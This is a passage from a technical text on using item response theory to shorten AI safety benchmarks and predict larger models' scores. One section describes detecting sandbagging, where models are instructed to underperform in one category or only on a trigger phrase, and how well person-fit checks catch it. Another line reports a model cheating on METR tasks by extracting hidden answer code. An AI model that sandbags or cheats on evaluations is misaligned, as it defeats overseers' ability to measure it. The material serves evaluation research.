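Item information is the amount by which one answer narrows the estimate of a model's ability:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P).$$

The information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. The table shows the information for two items of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 1.

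| Model | Ability | Chance of passing if $a = 2$ | Information if $a = 2$ | Information if $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | -2 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Matched | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Strong | 2 | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

One answer to the sharper item from the matched model is as informative as 14 answers from the weak or the strong model, whose answers are easy to predict. The sharper item is four times as informative as the other item for the matched model, but less informative for the weak and strong models. This is a drawback for a scaling regression, which needs models of very different ability.

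The factor $P(1-P)$ also appeared in the variance of a measured failure rate expressed in log-odds. If $m$ items all have a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, their total information is $m P(1-P)$, the reciprocal of that variance.

### Random, fixed and adaptive tests

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to give every model the same random subset of its items, which requires no calibration. The evaluator can instead choose a fixed subset of items by how informative they are. Ranking items by their total information over all the calibration models can produce a list suited to only some of those models. It is better to add one item at a time, each time choosing the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors.

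In adaptive testing, the evaluator starts with a guess at the model's ability, gives the model the item that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate based on the answer, and repeats. Suppose the first guess is 0, every item has a discrimination of 2, and the evaluator assumes before testing that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. If the model passes an item of difficulty 0, the estimate rises to 0.52, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.5. If the model fails that item, the estimate falls to 0.16.

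The assumed bell curve stabilises the estimate while there are few answers, but it also pulls every estimate towards the average. With a total information of 10, the estimate is on average about 10/11 of the true ability. A scaling regression fitted to such estimates would have a slope about 9% too flat, so evaluators should correct for this pull before extrapolating.

### Tests on safety benchmarks

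Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Each model answered each item once where possible. Five benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB, which disguises the requests in literary or scholarly styles. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that sound harmful, TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers, and Health-ORSC covers harm that depends on context.

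Estimates of full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error when they used about ten adaptively chosen items rather than ten random ones. The adaptive estimates also ranked the models in much the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The full benchmarks have several hundred items or more, so this method uses 97% to 99% fewer items.

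But testing ten random items saves just as many answers. If the error of a random subset is inversely proportional to the square root of its length, ten adaptive items estimate scores about as accurately as 15 to 23 random ones. This gain is useful but much smaller than the headline saving. With 25 items, the reduction in error relative to random subsets shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random subsets estimated the scores as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

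*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each, to find the shortest test that ranked ten held-out models with a correlation of at least 0.90 to the full benchmark. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports that the shorter tests used at least 80% fewer items wherever that correlation was attainable. The largest reduction was 99.7%, on AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 categories of risk. A later version of the paper raises that figure to 99.9%, because six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 were enough.

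The result is again less impressive when compared with random selection. Six random AIR-Bench items gave a correlation of only 0.73, but 38 gave 0.93 while still leaving out 99.3% of the items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so adaptive testing soon uses them up, while a larger random subset includes more of them by chance. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive testing. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, about 556 random items reached a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000.

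A rank correlation of 0.90 among ten models also allows substantial mistakes. If one model moves up four places and each model it passes drops one, the correlation is 0.88. A scaling regression uses the scores themselves, and a test can rank every model correctly while overstating the differences between their scores. The score errors in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are therefore more useful here than the rank correlations in either paper.

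Both teams chose their held-out models at random, so models of similar strength were available for calibration. Their results cover the scores of existing models and don't test predictions for stronger ones. In their plain-language summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that future models will need their own calibration.

### Whether one ability can stand for safety

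The formula above gives each model a single ability, so it fits a set of items well only if models that do well on one part also tend to do well on the rest. To check this across benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and analysed the correlations between them, using the 134 models with complete data. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The statistical checks gave conflicting results on whether the third factor is needed, but they clearly reject a single factor.

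A model's tendency to refuse requests is particularly hard to interpret as safety. Models that scored high on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between -0.67 and -0.77, because a model that refuses almost everything also refuses harmless requests. Averaging the three scores therefore cancels out much of the difference between models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the rank correlation between 25 adaptive items and the full average rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to estimate from a few items, but it goes up when a model refuses harmless requests, which few people would consider safer behavior.

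They also built a fixed test of 25 items for each of the three abilities. Compared with random subsets of the same size, these tests reduced the error by about 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

Predicting answers to even a single benchmark may require modelling more than one ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench items, holding back a fifth of the answers to test the predictions. A statistical model with one ability gave the actual answers a typical probability of 63%. Allowing each item a minimum pass rate raised this to 72%. Using three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, raised it to 77%. Ai2, an AI research institute, found that results on the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak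 benchmark mostly track safety, while results on its harmless prompts are more closely associated with general reasoning.

These results favour fitting a separate scaling regression for each ability when extrapolating to larger models. If reasoning improves with scale but willingness to refuse does not, a combined score could rise without the models becoming any more resistant to harmful requests. Statistics can help find benchmarks that mix abilities, but the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that showing a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure also takes knowledge of the subject.

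### Checking whether the answers can be trusted

A short test is of little use if the model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. IRT gives the probability of every answer, so it can also be used to identify suspicious combinations of answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which flags a model that fails easy items but passes hard ones. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every HarmBench item, only in their weakest category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They call all three sandbagging, a term more often used for deliberately poor performance on capability tests.

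With the threshold set to flag 10% of genuine models by mistake, the statistic caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate caught 84% of them. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. However, the ability comparison can't be used on a newly trained model, which has no earlier estimate. The models tested were following simple instructions, and a model trained to evade the checks would probably be harder to catch.

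When testing models over the internet, the evaluator also has to know that the provider is still serving the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked 16 such services 500 selected items each and compared the answers with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. One service had changed its behaviour within two months, and the verdict on its answers changed for 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when ordinary variation would change about 2%. If the evaluator missed such a change, a scaling regression could include a data point from the wrong model.

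### Paying for information by the token

Counting items doesn't account for differences in their cost. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Running GPT-4o on an average question from a task about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as running it on an average question from a task about world religions.

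The method estimates one general ability and three more specific ones for each model, then uses them to predict the model's scores on tasks it has not been tested on. At each step, it chooses the item that most reduces the total prediction variance across the items in a target set of benchmarks. This is a V-optimal rule like those for choosing models, but applied to items. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 items by less than 6.

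To account for token use, Krumdick and colleagues divide each item's expected benefit by the average number of tokens the calibration models needed for it. This cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing items only because they needed the fewest tokens worked poorly.

Dividing by the full cost worked well here, but in the running example it led the evaluator to test one small model after another. A cheap question can reveal as much about a model's general ability as an expensive one, but this may not hold if the safety metric concerns long tasks with tools, since short questions could fail to test the abilities those tasks require. Krumdick and colleagues call predictions for unseen tasks "extrapolation", but they chose the held-out models at random and did not test predictions for stronger models. Their main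 analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, so their costs can be very different.

### From abilities to a scaling regression

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do try to predict larger models. They fit ability, rather than the raw score, as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute. To turn the predicted ability $\theta$ back into a score, they average the chance of passing over all $N$ items:

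$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

Describing each pair of model and question separately would take one number per pair. Truong and colleagues had answers from 6,612 checkpoints to 37,682 questions, or about 249 million pairs. If each checkpoint has one ability and each question one difficulty, 44,294 numbers are enough, and giving each question a discrimination adds another 37,682. The number of parameters therefore grows with the sum of models and questions instead of their product. This reduction assumes that one ability explains all of a model's answers on a benchmark.

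They also use the probability a model gives to the correct choice, which carries more information than whether it answered correctly. In a simulation with questions that differed only in difficulty, probabilities from two models were enough to calibrate the questions, while pass/fail answers required at least 64 models. The probability of a free-text refusal isn't directly available, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from repeated samples.

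The main experiment used the *DataDecide* collection, which contains models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 datasets. Truong and colleagues calibrated the questions on the models trained on five of these datasets. For each model trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They fitted curves to the smaller models and predicted which of two datasets would give the better score at 1 billion parameters.

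The method did better than the alternatives on four of the ten benchmarks, did about as well as a conventional curve fitted to the probabilities on three, including MMLU, and found no useful trend on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to questions that are too similar in difficulty and discrimination. Fifty questions on each of ten benchmarks make 500 in total, so the saving is about 98.7%. The paper's figure of 99.9% corresponds to 50 questions out of the whole collection.

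This test goes beyond the fitted range of model sizes, but it uses capability benchmarks and models far smaller than current frontier systems, and it concerns the order of datasets rather than the size of the prediction error. The calibration set also appears to include models as large as the target. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to established benchmarks because it needs item difficulties from earlier answers.

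Calibrated items could improve the prediction in the running example. Suppose the models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have abilities of -1, 0 and 1, and the benchmark has equal numbers of items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 3, all with a discrimination of 2. The expected scores are 5%, 21% and 47%. A straight line fitted to their log-odds predicts 80% for the 1,000-billion-parameter target. If ability keeps rising at the same rate, the target's ability will be 2 and its expected score only 66%, because it will still fail most of the hardest items. The evaluator needs to know how difficult those items are to make the better prediction, but these three models alone would provide almost no passes for estimating that, since even the 100-billion-parameter model passes fewer than 2% of them.

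## Items that are too hard for small models or too easy for large ones

An item is most informative for a model that passes it about half the time, so an item that is informative for a small model is rarely informative for a much larger one. When a model fails nearly every item, its score shows a floor effect, and when it passes nearly every item, a ceiling effect. Two models at the same floor or ceiling get almost the same score, even if they differ greatly.

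A model of ability 3 passes an item with difficulty 3 and discrimination 1 half the time, and its answer provides 0.25 units of information. A model of ability 0 passes the same item 4.7% of the time, and its answer provides 0.045 units, less than a fifth as much. If the item's discrimination is 2, the weaker model's answer provides about a hundredth as much information as the stronger model's.

Items that are too hard for small models are a particular problem when predicting dangerous capabilities. If the tested models all score zero on a hacking test, the evaluator can't tell whether the next size up will also score zero or solve a quarter of the tasks.

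### What small models can't reveal about hard items

Easy items work better than hard ones for extrapolating ability to the target. Suppose the three tested models in the running example again have abilities of -1, 0 and 1, and each answers 100 items with a discrimination of 1. Ignoring model scatter, the standard error of the target's predicted ability is 0.34 if the items have difficulty 0 and 0.67 if they have difficulty 3. The evaluator would need almost four times as many of the harder items to get the same precision.

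However, converting the predicted ability into a score on hard items requires their difficulty and discrimination, which small models barely reveal. When a model's ability $\theta$ is far below an item's difficulty $b$, its chance of passing is approximately

$$P \approx e^{a(\theta - b)} = e^{-ab}\,e^{a\theta}.$$

Near ability 0, the pass rate depends almost entirely on the product $ab$. A difficult item with low discrimination can therefore have nearly the same pass rate as an easier item with higher discrimination.

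| Ability of the model | Pass rate if $a = 1$, $b = 3$ | Pass rate if $a = 2$, $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 (the target) | 27% | 73% |

An evaluator with models of ability -1 and 0 can distinguish the two items only by the gap between 1.8% and 0.7%. That gap reaches twice its standard error only after models of ability -1 have answered an item about 550 times.

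If no calibration model passes an item, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but then largely determines the item's parameters. Because the same prior applies to every hard item, the errors tend to go in the same direction and don't average out over a long benchmark.

The resulting error in the predicted score can be large. In the earlier example, the benchmark had equal numbers of items at difficulties 0, 1 and 3, all with a discrimination of 2, and the target's expected score was 66%. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives the hardest third a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 4. The predicted pass rate of the 100-billion-parameter model on those items would still be 1.8%, so the evaluator could not detect the mistake from that model's results. But the target's predicted pass rate on those items would rise from 12% to 50%, which would raise its predicted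 score from 66% to 79%.

### Estimating a stronger model's score from 50 items

Relationships learned from weaker models can be misleading when applied to a stronger one, even if the stronger model is available for testing. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from at least 84 models. The benchmarks measure accuracy on tasks such as language understanding and image recognition, not safety.

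For each benchmark, they first chose three quarters of the models at random as source models, whose complete results the methods could learn from. The methods then estimated the scores of the remaining models, the targets. They repeated the comparison with the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

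| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| IRT combined with clusters of similar items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Average corrected by a regression (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

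For similar models, selecting items carefully mattered little. A regression fitted to a random subset of items beat the IRT method, and searching 10,000 subsets improved the result only slightly.

For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average. Using 200 items barely reduced the error, so most of it was systematic rather than due to chance. The regression was fitted to the relation between answers to particular items and the full score among weak models, and that relation did not hold for strong ones. The IRT method's error grew much less, but it was still slightly higher than that of the plain average.

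AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models. It uses the target's answers to train a regression that predicts whether the target passes an item from which source models passed it. With $n$ tested items out of $N$, the estimate is

$$\bar{s} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\hat{s}_{\text{untested}} - \hat{s}_{\text{tested}}\right),$$

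where $\bar{s}$ is the target's average on the tested items and the two $\hat{s}$ terms are its average predicted scores on the untested and tested items. Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the regression predicts 58% for those items and 52% for the others. The tested items were apparently a little too easy, so the estimate falls to 54.3%.

Even if the regression is poor, the estimate approaches the true score as the number of tested items grows. But the gain from AIPW is modest, with the error for stronger models falling by an average of 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200. The regression also makes the same prediction for every item that all the source models fail, so it can't correct for a sample that contains too many of the easier ones.

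Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that errors were generally larger for target models whose pattern of passes and failures differed more from that of the source models. They concluded that averaging twice as many random items beats every method they tried. Their average results support this for stronger models, where averaging 100 items gives an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models, where it gives 3.3 points and either regression does better with 50 items.

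*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a newer method that can use models' saved answers even when the models answered different questions. The paper proves that this method needs no more new answers than methods restricted to shared questions. The proof only compares methods, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for models stronger than those that gave the saved answers.

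All these methods require at least some answers from the target, so none of them can predict the score of an untrained model.

### Giving small models graded help

Another approach is to make the hard items easier by a controlled amount. Van Adrichem and colleagues give a model part of the solution, measure how its score rises with the amount of help, and use the results to predict how a larger model will do with none. They call the amount of help the hint level, $H$, and tested three kinds of hint:

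- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At $H = 0.3$, it sees the first 30%.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden. At $H = 0.3$, 30% of the words are visible.
- Logit mixing adds a stronger model's scores for each possible next token, multiplied by $H$, to the tested model's own scores before choosing the token.

For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the worked solution so that the model could not simply copy it. They then fitted one curve to all the sizes and hint levels together. In the notation used earlier for a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling, it is

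$$y = \max\!\left(F,\; y_0 + L\,\sigma(\beta_1 z + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right),$$

where $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of scale and $F$ is the score at which the weakest models stay. Setting $H = 0$ gives the prediction for the original benchmark.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the curve runs from 0 to 1, each tenfold increase in scale adds 2 to the log-odds of passing, and a full hint adds 6.

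| Model | No hint | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1% | 1.8% | 27% |
| Ten times larger | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |

Without hints, both models would probably each pass zero or one of 100 items, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the effect of scale. With full hints, the pass rate rises from 27% to 73%, which makes the effect clear. The evaluator can then predict that a model another 100 times larger will pass 27% of the items without hints.

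Hints can distinguish two models that score zero without help only if the models differ in how well they use the hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrated this with a control that returned the correct answer with probability $H$ and otherwise let the model answer as usual. Every model that scores zero without help then scores exactly $H$, so the extra measurements can't distinguish these models. They also proved that no hint can distinguish them if its effect depends only on the score without hints.

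The method was tested on the Delphi ladder and four families of post-trained models, using GSM8K, competition mathematics problems from AIME, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Each forecast averaged the curves from truncation and masking. For the largest model, which was beyond the fitted range of sizes, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints. The test covered only capability benchmarks.

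The ordinary sigmoid was sometimes a very weak baseline. When fitted to the AIME scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. Hinted forecasts did better in 17 of the 19 comparisons in the main test, but that test covered only families where some models scored zero without hints and others did not, which is where hints should help most.

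Predicting the target's loss first and then converting it into a score did not solve the problem. On Delphi, this method was wrong by 16 to 24 points when both steps used only the small models, because the conversion from loss to score still relied on scores near zero. Adding stronger models from elsewhere fixed the conversion, but small errors in the predicted loss then caused large errors in the score.

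### Does help substitute for scale at a constant rate?

The hinted forecast depends on the assumption that a given amount of help always has the same effect as a given increase in scale. In the formula, a full hint has the same effect as $\beta_2/\beta_1$ tenfold increases in scale, whatever the size of the model. If scale has a smaller effect without hints than with them, the forecast will be too high. In the invented example, if a tenfold increase added only 1.5 to the log-odds without hints, the larger target would pass 12% of the items instead of 27%.

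Van Adrichem and colleagues checked the assumption of a constant exchange rate between scale and help by plotting lines of equal score, which should be straight and parallel if the assumption holds. The lines were roughly straight and parallel for several families, but the masking lines for Delphi flattened near the floor. Under truncation, Delphi models trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOPs scored at most 12% even when they saw the whole worked solution, so the hint could do little to separate them.

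The exchange rate also seems to depend on the kind of hint. When the Delphi target used more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, masking alone predicted scores that were substantially too low, and truncation alone predicted scores that were substantially too high. The average of the two predictions was much more accurate because the errors partly cancelled, but the method doesn't ensure that they will cancel for another benchmark or model family.

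Logit mixing fitted the assumption better on Delphi. Using models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, it predicted the target's GSM8K score to within 3 points. Over nine choices of which models to fit, the mean error was 3.3 points when scores were averaged over random seeds where several were available. The mean error rose to 10.2 points with only the original training run at each scale, so model scatter still needs to be measured when hints are used.

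On Qwen2.5, logit mixing initially fit poorly because some smaller models scored higher than larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models spread probability more evenly across tokens, so the same value of $H$ gave the stronger model more influence over them. Rescaling the scores largely corrected this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the problem.

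An evaluator can estimate the exchange rate separately for the smaller and larger tested models. The forecast is suspect if the two rates differ, but even if they agree, the rate may change between the largest tested model and the target model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test hints on a safety metric. They suggest starting an agent partway through a successful attempt at a task, which would suit a test of hacking ability. Refusals have no obvious equivalent of a partial solution. For resistance to attack, the hint might instead be more attempts for the attacker. In the mathematics tests, using the number of attempts as the hint level generally improved on the ordinary curve but did worse than truncation and masking combined.

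### When the strongest models outgrow the tasks

METR's task suite, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, illustrates the ceiling. It has more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR sets the difficulty of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them and averaging the times of those who succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. It measures capability, but METR often uses it when assessing risks from AI systems that act autonomously.

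From the formula that METR published in March 2026, a model with horizon $h$ completes a task that takes people time $t$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The log-odds of success are therefore $\beta(\ln h - \ln t)$. This resembles an IRT model with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty, except that the slope $\beta$ varies by model rather than by item. Because the difficulty is $\ln t$, METR can assign one to a task that no model has completed.

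Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks near that horizon. Most tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR then enlarged the suite, but reported in February 2026 that even the new version was nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Ability estimates quickly lose precision when a model is well above the hardest tasks. With 100 ordinary IRT items of equal difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of a model's ability is 0.20 if its ability matches the items' difficulty, 0.47 if it is three units higher, and 1.2 if it is five units higher. This is especially harmful in a scaling regression, because the largest tested model loses the most precision and has the greatest weight in the prediction.

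Disputed results can also matter more when models score near a benchmark's maximum. If only a few long tasks separate the strongest models, reclassifying a few runs can change the estimate considerably. METR found in June 2026 that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

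Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and small numbers of human attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

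This result is expected if most errors affect all the tasks alike. For example, doubling the human time for every task doubles every horizon and leaves the trend unchanged. But if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, the error would grow with difficulty and could alter the trend. The reanalysis could not test for this. The trend is also measured against release date, so it does not directly show how the horizon changes with model scale.

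METR has since added new tasks. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tests, including a constrained competition in training a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an updated set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and others that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, so every model would score zero if the task were graded pass or fail.

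Some research tasks fall between these extremes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Tasks with such success rates are informative about current models and leave room for stronger ones to improve. But OpenAI made these measurements itself on its own work, and an hour of that work may not be as difficult as an hour of work in METR's suite.

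### Building a pool of items for the whole range

No single difficulty suits every model, but some items are useful across a fairly wide range of models. For each model in the running example, the table shows the information from one answer to each of three items with a discrimination of 1.

| Item difficulty | 1 billion (ability -1) | 10 billion (ability 0) | 100 billion (ability 1) | Target (ability 2) |
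|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Items like the middle one can serve as anchors, which every model answers so that all the models can be placed on one ability scale. Moderate discrimination helps here, because items with higher discrimination are less informative about models whose ability is far from the item's difficulty. An anchor must also keep the same difficulty for every model. If its answer appears only in newer models' training data, it will make those models look more capable than they are.

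Anchors also let evaluators replace old items with harder ones. When METR enlarged its suite, it had results from both versions, so it could compare the old and new trends since 2023. It still relied on old measurements for the earliest models, and it found the same doubling time of 196 days over the whole period with either suite.

The pool also needs items that will be informative at the target model's ability level. If the target's predicted ability is 2, give or take 1, the evaluator should include items with difficulties from about 1 to 3. The evaluator can't calibrate the hardest of these with small models, but may be able to with strong models from other families. Those models need to answer both the anchors and the hard items, but they don't have to be in the scaling regression. If no existing model is strong enough, the evaluator has to estimate difficulty another way, such as from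 human completion times or graded hints. Within each band of difficulty, choosing items at random is safer than choosing those that best separated the weaker models, because the relations that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt learned from weaker models failed for stronger ones.

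## Dividing the budget between models, items and repeated samples

After choosing the sizes of the test models and a pool of items, an evaluator has to decide how many models and items the budget should cover. More items make each model's score more precise, but the same money could pay for testing more models. The best split depends on how much models of the same size differ, how rare failures are, and whether every model answers the same items.

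### How many items per model

Suppose the evaluator draws $m$ fresh items at random for each model and measures its failure rate. The score then deviates from the scaling curve with variance

$$t^2 + \frac{v}{m}.$$

Here $t$ is the standard deviation of the model scatter and $v$ is the variance of a single answer, which is $p(1-p)$ for a model that fails with probability $p$. The running example combined these two terms into $s^2$.

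Let $K$ be the fixed cost of including a model and $c$ the cost of one item. A budget $B$ covers $B/(K + cm)$ models. As a weighted sum of the scores, the prediction has a variance that is inversely proportional to the number of models, as long as the share of tests at each size stays the same. It is therefore proportional to

$$\left(t^2 + \frac{v}{m}\right)(K + cm) = t^2K + vc + t^2cm + \frac{vK}{m}.$$

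Only the last two terms depend on $m$. One rises with $m$ and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{K}{c}\cdot\frac{v}{t^2}}.$$

For a failure rate of 20%, $v$ is 0.16. If models of the same size differ by about 5 percentage points ($t = 0.05$) and including a model costs as much as 100 items, the best number of items per model is $\sqrt{100 \times 64} = 80$. The table shows the results of other choices with a budget of $18{,}000c$.

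| Items per model | Models the budget covers | Variance of the prediction, relative to the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 128 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 160 | 69 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 3.6 |

With 1,000 items per model, the variance is about 3.6 times the minimum achievable for the same total spending. Item noise is then only 6% of each score's variance, so most of the answers go towards reducing an error that is already small. The variance rises slowly near its minimum, though, so a guess at $t$ that is too high or too low by a factor of two changes $m^*$ by a factor of two but raises the variance by only 12%.

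The formula applies to each model size separately if $K$, $c$ or $v$ varies with size. If a developer trains a model for \$10,000 and pays one cent per answer, $K/c$ is a million and the best number of items is 8,000. Most safety benchmarks contain fewer items than that, so the developer should use every item. For a model that anyone can download, $K$ is close to zero and the formula gives very few items and many models.

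Often those models don't exist. An evaluator with only four suitable models can't use fewer items in order to test more models, so adding items always helps, though each added item helps less than the last. Going from 80 items to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation of each score from 6.7 to 5.2 percentage points, and no number of items can bring it below 5.

### New items or repeated samples

Repeating an item is usually a poor substitute for adding a new one. The variance of an answer has two parts: $v_b$, which comes from differences between items, and $v_w$, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers to the same item. With $r$ answers to each of $m$ items, the item noise is

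$$\frac{v_b}{m} + \frac{v_w}{mr}.$$

For a fixed number of answers $mr$, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them among items, and the first is smallest when each answer is to a different item. If the two parts are both 0.08, 200 answers to 200 items give a variance of 0.0008, while ten answers to each of 20 items give 0.0044. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proves the same point for human ratings of translations.

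Repeats become worthwhile when items are expensive to write. If a new item costs $k$ on top of the cost of each answer, the same calculation as before gives

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{k}{c}\cdot\frac{v_w}{v_b}},$$

so with equal variances and an item that costs as much as 25 answers, the evaluator should ask each one five times. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a related rule for language models that grade answers. Repeats are more valuable there because part of the grading noise falls with the square of the number of calls.

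Repeats are also useful once the items run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance of an MMLU score to the choice of items. Its method therefore adds new items first, then varies the wording of the prompts once all 200 available items are in use. This roughly halved the error. Repeats can also show that a score is already precise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that repeats some tasks and reports a narrower confidence interval if the answers agree. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling of the same 1,100 outputs. Both papers measured capabilities, in models that the researchers could test directly.

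Items that look new may be near copies of one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates mathematics problems from templates. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, and 2.7 when each problem came from a different template. The usual correction divides the number of items by $1 + (g-1)\rho$, where $g$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to items from the same source. With ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.3, 100 items give about as much precision as 27 independent ones. Many safety benchmarks also contain groups of similar prompts, such as the same request disguised in several ways, so the $m$ in the formulas above should be this corrected number.

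Researchers can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. Qiu used results from ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering test, to predict how much the standard deviation would grow for 119 other systems. The predictions were typically accurate to within 3% when the items came from at least two repositories.

### When every model answers the same items

So far each model has received its own random items. In practice, evaluators nearly always give every model the same subset, so the errors from choosing items don't average out across models.

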